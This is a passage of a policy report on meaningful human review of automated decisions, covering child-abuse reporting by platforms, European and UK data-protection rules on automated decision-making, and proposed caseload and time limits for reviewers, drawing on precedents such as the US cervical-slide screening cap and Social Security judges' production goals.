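|---|---|---|
| 440,419 | First half of 2025 | Reports related to AI |
| 1.5 million | All of 2025 | Reports related to generative AI |
| About 1.1 million | All of 2025 | The part of the 1.5 million that came from Amazon AI Services |
| More than 182,000 | All of 2025 | Users possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material |

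The half-year figure comes from a letter by Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The figure probably includes some of Amazon's reports, because all the other companies together account for only about 400,000 reports in the full year. Another 133,000 reports did not contain enough information to tell how AI was involved, according to the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

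Amazon scanned public web data for known abuse material before training its own models on it, and reported 1,098,047 possible instances. These reports were not about people using AI to abuse children. People later checked the instances and found that 99.6 percent were false positives, Amazon (2026) told Grassley. The company confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. Without the retracted reports, the 1.5 million falls to about 400,000.

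A scan that makes few mistakes per image can still produce mostly false reports if real matches are rare enough. Amazon's letter does not give the number of images scanned, but if Amazon scanned 10 billion, one mistake per 9,000 images would account for all the false positives. Amazon's matching may also have been looser than Google's, so its error rate is weak evidence about the files in the court cases. But it supports Thacker's refusal to accept without evidence that Google's matching was "exceedingly reliable".

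Checking first would have been affordable. At ten seconds an image, Amazon's reviewers could have looked at all 1.1 million in about 3,000 hours.

### Unopened, irrelevant and incomplete reports

Failing to check a report and leaving information out of it are different faults that need different remedies. A report that nobody checked may still be accurate and useful, and a moderator may check a file carefully but send it without the user's location.

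| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the platform opened the file | 125 of the 156 files in the Lowers case | A moderator views the file, or police get a warrant |
| The content is not child exploitation | TikTok reported images of adults | Better detection and a human check before reporting |
| The report lacks essential information | 96 percent of Grindr's 2025 reports had no location | Software that fills in the location and account details |

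Amazon's reports had all three faults. Human reviewers could remove the false positives, but they could not identify a suspect for an image collected from the public web. Amazon has since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images where it could, which should help get the images taken down.

Grassley wrote to eight companies in April 2026 about their child-abuse reports. By August, NCMEC said all eight had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm what it finds on the public web before reporting it. xAI resubmitted old reports with fuller user and location details, and TikTok sends far fewer irrelevant reports.

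### Meta's reply

Meta (2026) told Grassley that it was disappointed by NCMEC's description of its reports. It said the high number of reports reflects its investment in detection and does not mean that abuse is worse on its apps. It acknowledged a temporary increase in duplicate reports in mid-2025, after it expanded scanning on Instagram, and said it had fixed the problem.

Meta also blamed part of the police backlog on NCMEC. In September 2025, the two had agreed on a new category for reports of less serious sexual conversations, which NCMEC was supposed to pass on for information only. Instead, a coding error at NCMEC sent these reports directly to the task forces. Meta says that fixing the error cut the number of reports task forces received about matters other than abuse material by around 45 percent. If so, Meta had already marked many of the low-value tips that officers received as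 less urgent.

The error doesn't explain why some reports lacked evidence. Meta uses a model that predicts users' ages to identify children who claim to be adults. Police told Meta they could not persuade judges to authorize requests for records because its reports did not adequately explain why it thought a user was a child. Meta has since added an explanation of the technology and at least 30 messages of conversation to text-based reports. Meta does not say in its letter how often its staff open a file before reporting it.

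### Should someone view every file?

Requiring moderators to open every file would expose them to a great deal of disturbing material. Platforms sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. At ten seconds an image and a minute a video, viewing each one once would take about 520,000 hours. If platforms limited each person to two hours of viewing a day, they would need more than 1,000 people, at a time when Meta and TikTok are cutting moderators.

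Much of that viewing would be repetition, since only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos were unique. Hash matching spares people from seeing the same abuse again and lets NCMEC's analysts concentrate on newer images, which may show a child still in danger. Under Wilson, a moderator viewing one user's copy of a file does not allow police to open another user's copy, so a strict viewing rule would undo much of the benefit of matching.

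A queue for human viewing could also delay urgent reports. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

Platforms could avoid most of these problems by having a moderator open one matched file in each report. Police could then view that file at once and use it to seek a warrant for the others. In an urgent case, the platform could send the report immediately and later add a record that a moderator had viewed a file. Thacker's ruling requires only that someone view the file before the police do, and in the Lowers case there were eight months to do so. Police could not learn from one file whether the rest were false matches, so a platform with Amazon's error rate would still have to check them all.

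### What became of Stanford's recommendations

The Stanford researchers concluded in 2024 that volume was only part of the problem. Two reports might look the same to an officer, each about one uploaded file, but one would lead nowhere while the other would uncover ongoing abuse. The researchers blamed poor reports from platforms, slow technical progress at NCMEC, and legal limits on NCMEC and the police. NCMEC was reluctant even to put best practices in writing, because telling platforms what to look for could make the platforms government agents too.

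Congress has acted on the researchers' recommendation that platforms keep reported material longer. Platforms previously had to keep it for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time police asked for more information. The researchers wanted at least 180 days and preferably a year. xAI says it now keeps the data for 12 months under the REPORT Act.

Platforms have responded in part to the recommendation that they invest in more complete reports, mostly after Grassley's letters. Grindr, for example, promised to connect its systems to NCMEC's automated reporting channel, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. The researchers also recommended that platforms have specialist child-safety investigators, that an independent group publish a list of the most useful fields on the form, and that NCMEC get a larger technical budget and work more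 with outside researchers. The committee's summaries of its inquiry do not report progress on any of these.

The researchers also urged the Supreme Court to settle whether a hash match is enough for police to open a file without a warrant. Lower courts have since become more divided. Michael Gasper, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, asked the Supreme Court to take up the question, and Wisconsin opposed his request in its *Brief in Opposition* (June 2026).

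## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

When US courts consider a child-abuse report, they ask whether anyone at the platform opened the file. European data protection law requires more than that, because the reviewer must consider the case and be able to change the result. Otherwise, the law treats the decision as made by software alone. Regulators agree that a token check is not enough, but they are much vaguer about how long a meaningful review takes.

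### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal consequences for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal consequences. An organization can fully automate such a decision only under an exception, such as when a contract requires it, and usually must let the person affected ask for human intervention afterward. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act applies similar wording to complaints about account bans.

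An agency cannot avoid Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by having an official click "approve" on every result. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its guidelines that an organization "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention*, 2025). If the official would have approved any result, the claimant gets the same decision that the software would have made alone.

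The legal rule covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that use machine learning. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, thinks meaningful review is generally easier to organize for fixed rules, because a reviewer can follow how they produced the result.

### Authority, competence and all the relevant data

Under the European guidelines, meaningful human involvement depends on reviewers having the authority and competence to change a decision and considering all the relevant data. The Dutch regulator's paper explains what each of these criteria means in practice.

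Reviewers have authority if they are allowed to overrule the software and do so when necessary, so formal permission may not be enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Poland's job-seeker profiling. Clerks could change any result but rarely did. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited corrections, and one clerk recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

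Competence means that the reviewer could make the decision without the software and understands in general how the software reaches its results. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that an Austrian court has ruled that an organization must train and instruct reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Arkansas would have struggled to meet the competence requirement because nobody on its staff could explain the home care algorithm.

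The relevant data can include facts the software never had. In one of the Dutch examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated. This requirement takes the most time because someone has to read the evidence in every case, whereas an agency can grant authority in a memo and provide training once a year.

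### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions involving accounts that people relied on for their income, and for telling drivers too little about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This was the largest recent penalty under Article 22. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that it was the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law.

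The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers the company suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

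Uber's software deactivated accounts "with no human review at all", according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. If so, this was an easy case under Article 22. If Uber had paid staff to click through the suspensions, the regulator would have had to judge whether their involvement was real. The fine is a strong warning against having no reviewer but gives little guidance on how much review is enough. Uber has appealed.

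The Dutch paper gives a hypothetical example of what a reviewer could have added. A delivery company's algorithm selects customer complaints for investigation based on the rating. A person then judges whether the complaint is specific and serious, because a vague one may be an attempt to harass the delivery worker. A reviewer who saw only the driver's average rating could not make that judgment.

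### When a score largely settles the decision

Sometimes one organization produces a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and lenders use the result when someone applies for a loan. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether Article 22 could apply when the lender made the final decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a lender's decision depends mainly on an automated score, even if a person makes the final decision, according to a government letter in a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2025). An agency therefore can't avoid the rule by buying a fraud score from a contractor and having its own staff sign the result.

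The ruling still leaves room for scores used only to choose which files to read. In advice to the Dutch government, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) said public bodies could use automated risk selection without a specific law if they had checked for discrimination beforehand and a person then meaningfully assessed whether there should be consequences. Nevada's food aid model, which ranks cases by risk of error, would fit this description if caseworkers investigated high-scoring files with an open mind, but not if a high score were nearly enough to get a household's benefits cut.

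Outsiders can't easily tell whether a decision depends "mainly" on a score. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases, according to an external audit that EDPS cites. Officers might agree that often because the tool is good or because they never question it. EDPS suggests that organizations should presume the system is deciding by itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That would be a sensible default, but EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

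### The UK's new Article 22A

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Chapter III Rights of the data subject* requires anyone applying the definition to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The definition does not mention time or caseloads.

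The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and do not apply to earlier decisions. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they replace a general ban and its narrow exceptions with a more permissive system based on safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, says employers can choose between involving a person meaningfully and automating a decision with safeguards (*Meaningful human involvement*). Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would affect many disability benefits.

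An organization that automates a decision must explain it, let the person affected respond to it and challenge it, and provide human intervention on request. The person can give the reviewer new evidence, and the reviewer should have access to the original facts the system used, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). Under Article 22A, none of these safeguards applies if a human reviewer was already meaningfully involved in the decision. Claimants may still have other appeal rights, but an agency that presents a token check as meaningful can leave them with fewer protections than one that openly automates its decisions.

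The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 tries to prevent this. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

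The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Organizations should also record how the reviewer was involved. Neither this chapter nor the one on safeguards specifies how long a reviewer needs for a case, how many cases a reviewer can handle or what to do about production targets. The safeguards chapter sets a one-month deadline for answering a challenge, with up to two more months in complex cases. This limits how long the claimant waits but doesn't guarantee the reviewer any reading time.

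The last criterion may also be narrower than the European test. It refers to data "on which the decision was based", whereas the Dutch regulator expects reviewers to be able to look beyond what the algorithm used. In HMRC's child benefit checks, a reviewer who looked only at the travel data might have met this criterion as drafted but would have missed the payroll records. The suspensions of autumn 2025 came before Article 22A, so the old rule would govern them.

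Many benefits agencies use rules engines, and the ICO's draft says that a system that only applies a simple rule that a person set, such as a shop accepting only certain payment cards, may not be making a decision at all. An agency could try to use this argument for a fixed income limit. However, the draft treats an automated evaluation of benefit entitlement based on profiling as a decision. Australia's Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings from annual records, which looks much closer to such an evaluation than to rejecting a payment card.

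The ICO's guidance was probably still a draft in late 2026. The consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), and on November 13 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected before the end of the year (*Automated decision making*, 2026). The code could address reviewers' time and caseloads. The ICO has reason to be more specific, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

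### What regulators say about time and pressure

The Dutch regulator addresses workload most directly. Its March 2025 consultation paper says that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. The regulator sets no minimum time because "there is no ideal time unit, as this depends on the context", but it expects decisions with less serious consequences to need less time.

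The paper also warns that an emphasis on efficiency, daily quotas or commercial targets may leave reviewers too little time, or lead them not to use the time they have. Organizations should ask how long reviewers usually spend on a case, how many cases they assess each day and whether they must meet a minimum. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance that July and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

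The EDPS tells organizations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review". It contrasts checking that a photograph shows someone driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the driver is committing an offense. It also warns that time limits, cost limits and profit targets can undermine a reviewer's work.

More time would not remove the pressure on reviewers to serve their employer's interests. EDPS cites research with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The Dutch paper gives the example of an imaginary insurance intermediary that tells reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favor too often. Clinicians who work for Medicare's vendors may face similar pressure.

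Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of that oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Reviewers therefore have a reason to check more than whether the software followed its own rules, but the provision does not specify how many cases managers should assign them.

| Text | Status | Time for each review | Caseload and pressure |
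|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22A, UK GDPR | In force since February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ICO draft guidance, chapters on involvement and safeguards | Consultation closed in May 2026 | No amount given, but review must come before the decision takes effect | Not mentioned |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consultation version | Finished guidance followed in July 2025 | "No ideal time unit" | Quotas and targets may leave too little time |
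| EDPS paper | Advisory, September 2025 | "Appropriate and sufficient", depending on the decision | Time, cost and profit pressure can undermine review |
| Article 14(2), AI Act | Part of the 2024 Act | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these passages sets a minimum number of minutes or a maximum number of cases.

### Forty seconds per file

Suppose a benefits officer is well trained, has full authority to reject the software's proposals and has an average of 40 seconds per file. With 360 minutes of review time a day, the officer would decide 540 cases, compared with 18 at 20 minutes each.

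The officer passes the tests of authority and competence, so the result depends on whether 40 seconds is enough to consider the relevant data. It is enough for some files, such as the Dutch paper's example of a fraud alert triggered by an unusually large amount, which a person would quickly recognize as a misplaced comma. But if the software proposes to stop a disabled person's payments and the file contains 30 pages of medical records, the officer has little more than a second per page. The officer would then be approving a summary, and the decision should count as solely automated.

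The officer could also average 40 seconds a file by spending about 13 minutes on one file in every 20 and approving the other 19 unread. The ICO's draft applies its criteria to each decision, so those 19 claimants would have had no meaningful human involvement.

A regulator would probably reach the same conclusion about the complicated files under the Dutch or UK guidance. The agency could still dispute it, since neither text says that 40 seconds is too short. It could present a policy giving the officer authority, a training certificate and a system that makes every document available. To respond, the regulator would need to know which documents the officer had opened.

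The Philadelphia authorizer, who worked under US law, spent about seven times as long on each claim as the officer in this example, yet only the document log showed how little of each file the authorizer had opened.

### Should the law set a number?

Regulators have good reasons not to set a single minimum review time for loans, benefits and account bans alike. Any one figure would be arbitrary. Ten minutes would be far too long for a misplaced comma and far too short for a veteran's file of several thousand pages. A minimum would also be easy to evade, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Managers might even treat the minimum as the normal time for every case and discourage staff from taking longer.

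Without a specific figure for review time, an agency can comply on paper. An auditor can inspect documents showing reviewers' authority, training and access to data, but an agency can interpret "sufficient time" as whatever its budget allows. Time is also the most expensive of these requirements, so an agency under pressure gains most by interpreting it loosely. A claimant who suspects a hurried review has no agreed figure to cite and usually cannot find out how long the review took.

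The agency could be required to measure how much time reviewers need. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends testing a system with reviewers before launch and measuring the time they need. It also suggests going through the process with them several times, using synthetic data if necessary. An agency could do this separately for each type of case, publish the results and explain any large gap between the measured time and the time its staff get.

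Suppose testing showed that reviewers need 20 minutes for a disability file, but the agency's staffing allowed only 40 seconds. The agency would then have to hire reviewers, automate fewer decisions or admit that its review was not meaningful. Basing the minimum on testing seems better than setting a universal minimum or having none, although an agency that runs its own tests has an incentive to choose easy files. Legislators can also set numerical caseload limits for particular programs.

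### How US public law differs

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. When a government agency tries to take away a benefit, the main constitutional protection is due process, which requires fair notice and a fair chance to be heard. It restricts only the government, so a user banned by a private platform cannot rely on it against the company.

Due process mainly protects a person's ability to contest a decision, whereas Article 22 regulates how the organization made it. A US agency therefore gains little from a token reviewer, because a claimant's right to a hearing does not depend on whether a person or software made the first decision. The weakness of relying on a hearing is that many people never reach one. For many of the Michigan claimants whom MiDAS accused of fraud, the hearing was the first point at which a person would review their case.

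Program rules fill some of the gap. Medicare's prior authorization pilot requires clinician review, which resembles the European competence requirement. Arizona's law, which requires individual review of private insurers' denials, goes further. Such rules can fit the decision more closely than a general privacy law, but they protect only the people in that program or state. If a benefits program has no such rule, a reviewer may not read a claimant's file carefully until the claimant appeals.

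## Proposed limits on reviewer workload

European regulators do not specify how many files a reviewer may decide in a day. US law limits people who check cervical slides for signs of cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours. The agencies that handle veterans' and Social Security claims have instead set minimum workloads, which push reviewers to work faster.

### Four kinds of limit

A caseload ceiling caps how many cases a reviewer may take in a given period. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has a narrow one for the administrative law judges who hear disability appeals. Under an April 2022 memorandum with the judges' union, SSA needs a judge's approval to schedule more than a certain number of complex cases, such as those with very large files, in a day. A later update to GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) describes the memorandum but does not give the number.

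A minimum time per case would guarantee time for each file, rather than only limiting the day's total workload. The Dutch data protection regulator comes closest to proposing such a minimum. It wants organizations to measure how long reviewers need, but it declined to name a figure.

A staffing ratio ties the number of reviewers to the number of decisions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want benefits agencies to add staff as algorithmic decisions increase. For content moderators, UNI Global Union demands "safe staffing levels" in *The People Behind the Screens*. Neither gives a ratio. VA officials have said that AI will not replace human claims processors (Robles, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, 2026), but that doesn't settle how many claims each processor will get.

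A release limit restricts the software rather than the reviewer. The agency works out how many decisions its staff can check properly and lets the system issue no more than that. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a version for patent offices, courts and journals. The UK tax authority, HMRC, restarted its child benefit checks at 50 new inquiries a week, which resembles a release limit, though HMRC may not have based that number on staff capacity.

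| Limit | Who proposes or uses it | Number | How an office could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload ceiling | SSA and its judges' union, for complex cases | Not given by GAO | Assign each reviewer longer files |
| Minimum time per case | Dutch regulator recommends measuring the time needed | None | Leave files open unread |
| Staffing ratio | Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban; UNI Global Union | None | Count staff who rarely review |
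| Release limit | *Flow-by-Flow*; HMRC's new checks resemble one | 50 inquiries a week at HMRC | Underestimate the minutes a case needs |

### One hundred slides a day

In the 1980s some US laboratories paid Pap smear screeners by the slide or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. The Wall Street Journal exposed these "Pap mills" in November 1987, and Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year, as Paxton recounts in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010). A hurried screener may miss abnormal cells, and a patient who gets a normal result has no reason to question it.

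The rule is section 493.1274 of the federal health regulations, available in the government's online code, the eCFR. The limit of 100 covers a person's work at all laboratories combined and assumes at least eight hours of screening. Anyone who screens for less time gets a proportionate share:

maximum slides = hours spent screening × 100 / 8

That limit works out to 12.5 slides an hour, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

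Laboratories must not use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener and reassesses it at least every six months, based on the accuracy of the screener's readings. To check accuracy, a qualified colleague re-examines at least 10 percent of the cervical cases that screeners called negative, before patients get their results. The sample must include cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cancer. A supervisor also confirms every abnormal result.

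Ann Moriarty, who chaired the college's cytopathology committee, said the number had no scientific backing. Bredt estimated that 95 to 99 percent of screeners were at the maximum, so personal limits vary less than the rule suggests. California limits screeners to 80 slides a day, and New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) uses the same figure for gynecologic slides in its laboratory standards.

If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen everything that person examined that day. Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch a violation on its own. Managers checked the daily total but rarely worked out the hourly rate, which required a calculator and awkward paper forms. A benefits agency would have less excuse for not checking the rate, because its case management software could calculate it automatically.

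### When a machine selects what the screener sees

The rule on slides also covers people who check a machine's work, which makes it a useful precedent for AI review. Imaging devices pick out 10 or 22 areas of a slide, depending on the model, for the screener to examine. The screener can call the slide negative if all of those areas look normal, but must examine the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. The devices perform one narrow task and are not AI agents.

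Under the regulation, laboratories must follow the manufacturer's instructions for these devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first device in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and later approved a competitor's with a limit of 170. Yet Moriarty said most studies found that screeners handled only about 30 to 50 percent more slides with a machine's help. A limit of 130 to 150 would have matched that gain, but the limit of 200 allowed screeners to hurry.

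Elsheikh (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the devices' most striking effect was higher productivity rather than better detection. According to a summary in the pathology magazine CAP Today, faster screening cancels out the improvement in accuracy. An agency that buys an AI summary tool faces the same choice between using the saved time to review cases more carefully and using it to review more cases.

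In 2010 the FDA clarified how to count the slides. A slide on which the screener views only the selected areas counts as half, and one that also needs a full examination counts as one and a half. If 20 percent of slides need the full examination, the average slide counts as

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7

and the screener can examine 100 / 0.7, or about 143, in a day. If half of them need it, the maximum falls back to 100. Screeners who look further therefore get more time. The VA's production targets give its claims processors the opposite incentive.

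CMS enforces the slide limit in laboratories, but its public guide to the AI prior authorization pilot doesn't mention timing clinicians' reviews.

### Why benefit files are harder to count

Slides are similar enough for a daily count to be a useful measure of workload. Benefit files range from a single pay stub to thousands of pages of medical records, so a limit of 20 cases a day could be generous in one office and unreasonable in another. An agency would have to weight its files, as the FDA did with half-slides.

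*Flow-by-Flow* suggests a formula for scoring a case's difficulty that uses only things a computer can count. It divides each count by the median for past cases, rounds any ratio below 1 up to 1, raises each ratio to the power of a weight, and multiplies the results. If both weights are 1, a disability claim with three times the median number of pages and twice the median number of conditions scores 6. An office would have to estimate the weights from its own records of review time, because nobody has yet validated such a score. Page counts will also miss some of the difficulty, since a short file with two contradictory doctors' letters may take longer to review than a long, consistent one.

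The laboratory rule also relies on knowing that false negatives are the mistakes likely to go unnoticed, which is why laboratories rescreen negatives. In benefits, claimants are unlikely to report overpayments, and many people who are wrongly denied never appeal, so an agency would need to recheck both grants and denials.

A laboratory with too many slides can turn away customers, who can go to a competitor, but a benefits agency is usually the only place to apply. Outside inspectors also check laboratories, whereas a benefits agency that set its own limit could quietly raise it during a backlog.

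### Social Security's target of 500 to 700 cases

In October 2007, SSA's chief administrative law judge set a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year for each judge, when 56 percent of judges were deciding fewer than 500. The pressure came from management, not software. SSA told GAO that it had used trend data and some regional managers' opinions, but it had not documented how it chose the range.

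A judge who works 1,800 hours a year has about 3.6 hours for each of 500 cases, or 2.6 hours for each of 700. In that time, the judge has to read the file, hold the hearing and check the written decision. According to SSA's data, the average file had grown fivefold by the time of GAO's report. If the average file took 45 minutes to read in 2007 and reading time grew in proportion, reading alone would now take 3.75 hours, more than the 3.6 hours available at 500 cases. In GAO's survey, 47 of 54 judges called the expectation too high. They came from six selected offices, so their views may not represent those of all of SSA's roughly 1,350 judges.

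SSA also expected judges to schedule at least 50 hearings a month. The president of their union said judges could face discipline for scheduling fewer, according to Government Executive's *Biden Admin. Suspends Immigration Judge Quotas, Prompting Similar Requests Elsewhere* (2021).

The judges' union had already sued over the annual goal, arguing that it was really a quota and led judges to grant benefits they would otherwise deny. An award might take three pages, while a denial takes longer because the judge has to write it to withstand an appeal. "The easy way out is to pay the case," Randall Frye, then the union's president, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

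The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in January 2015. Posner's opinion in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015) accepted that a higher quota could make the work worse and compared the judges to a poultry worker whose conveyor belt speeds up, but held that the law protecting judges' independence did not cover the unintended side effects of a genuine production quota. Posner suggested that a more extreme rule, such as limiting every hearing to 15 minutes, might raise a serious due process problem. The same year, another federal appeals court upheld the firing of a judge who had missed SSA's productivity requirements, according to the law blog California Social Security Attorney (2015).

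Posner noted evidence that the judges who decide the most cases grant benefits more often. This doesn't prove that haste causes grants, since judges who are inclined to grant may finish sooner. But it fits the union's argument that a rushed reviewer will favor whichever decision takes less work. That decision is an award for a Social Security judge, but it may be a denial over a missing document for a food aid caseworker.

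SSA still considered the range reasonable in August 2024. It told GAO that it was not holding judges to the goal, because there were too few hearings for most of them to reach it, but that the goal could matter again if appeals increased. Appeals could increase soon, because SSA is deciding initial disability claims faster, which lets denied applicants request hearings sooner. In *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), SSA says it decided these claims 40 days faster in fiscal year 2026 than in 2024 and cut the backlog of initial claims by 23 percent.

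### The moderators' protocols

In June 2025 an alliance of content moderators' unions published eight protocols for safer working conditions. UNI Global Union's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025) reports that the alliance asked companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt protections throughout their supply chains. The most specific protocol would limit each moderator to one hour a day and five hours a week of "egregious" content. The unions also want no quotas for such content, and they want productivity targets for other material to reflect its complexity.

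These limits are meant to protect moderators' health, but some would also help the users whose posts moderators judge. UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and that people watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Productivity bonuses made up as much as half of some interviewees' pay, which resembles the laboratories' old practice of paying by the slide. Unions have an interest in stressing the worst conditions, and moderators who respond to a union survey may not be typical, so these accounts are better evidence that such practices exist than of how common they are.

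The one-hour limit would require many more people. Viewing every file that platforms reported to NCMEC in 2025 would take 520,000 hours. If each moderator viewed these files for five hours a week, 48 weeks a year, the work would need nearly 2,200 moderators, who would spend the rest of their time on other material.

The protocols are demands and do not bind the platforms. Moderators at the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Colombia have won a collective agreement, which followed a global deal between the company and UNI in 2022. UNI does not mention a caseload limit in describing either agreement.

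### Limiting what the software releases

Two papers from August 2026 consider what happens when AI produces more than people can check. In one, Reid and colleagues list overloaded human oversight among the failures that can arise when AI agents interact. They offer a framework for thinking about such risks but do not measure how often they occur.

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring cannot solve the problem for long if the volume of work keeps compounding. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. The paper simulates a scheme that limits submissions and adds a longer wait for those scored as complex. In the median run, this delays the shortage by three years compared with training and hiring alone. The simulation uses assumed numbers, and the advantage disappears in most runs if people learn to get around the complexity score within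 about six years.

The argument about growth is mathematically correct, but it fits benefits agencies less well than patent offices. The paper limits the argument to fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like. An agency that searches its own records for overpayments decides how many people to investigate, and the number of claimants can't grow by 30 percent a year forever.

The paper also cites evidence about review time from a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their greater experience should have improved their work, so the loss of time is a plausible cause. This study comes closer to testing the effect of workload than the studies of Polish clerks or Colorado adjudicators, although patent review is very different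 from deciding who gets food aid.

A release limit for a benefits agency could work as follows. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers with 300 minutes a day each and reserves a fifth of that time for second checks. It has 4,800 minutes left. Testing shows that a wage mismatch takes 12 minutes to review and a proposal to end disability benefits takes 40. Each day, an AI agent drafts 600 mismatch notices and 60 disability terminations, which would need 9,600 minutes, twice what the agency has. If the agency gives priority to the disability cases, the limit works out like this:

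| Situation | Minutes available | Disability cases released | Mismatches released | Mismatches held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 4,800 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
| Five reviewers absent | 3,600 | 60 | 100 | 500 |
| Disability files take 60 minutes, not 40 | 4,800 | 60 | 100 | 500 |
| Ten more reviewers | 7,200 | 60 | 400 | 200 |

A draft the agency holds back has no effect, so the claimant keeps getting paid. Storing 400 extra drafts a day would add 2,000 to the backlog each week, and the evidence in them would become outdated. The agency would do better to have the agent draft fewer notices, limited to the mismatches with the strongest evidence.

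The limit falls automatically when staff are missing. When experienced staff arrived late in 2025, HMRC postponed the payroll check. Under such a rule, it would have had to send fewer letters instead.

*Flow-by-Flow* recommends applying the cap to the time reviewers actually spend, not to an estimate. Reviewers then finish fewer files when the files are harder than expected. If the agency instead releases a fixed number of files and expects them all back by evening, reviewers have to rush whenever it has underestimated the time needed.

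Outsiders could check such a limit if agencies published the number of reviewers, their hours and the measured time per case. Recent announcements about AI tools include only some of this information. Michigan reported the number of reviews done by its food aid tool, which is a measure of output. Nevada estimated the time needed to check a drafted appeal ruling, and a limit could be calculated from that estimate and the hours its referees have available.

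### Queues, costs and idle minutes

The most serious objection is that limits make people wait. A family that has applied for food aid gains little from a careful review that starts three months later. A release limit therefore makes most sense for decisions that take something away, such as debts, suspensions and terminations. Delaying these decisions costs the agency money but doesn't leave the claimant without support.

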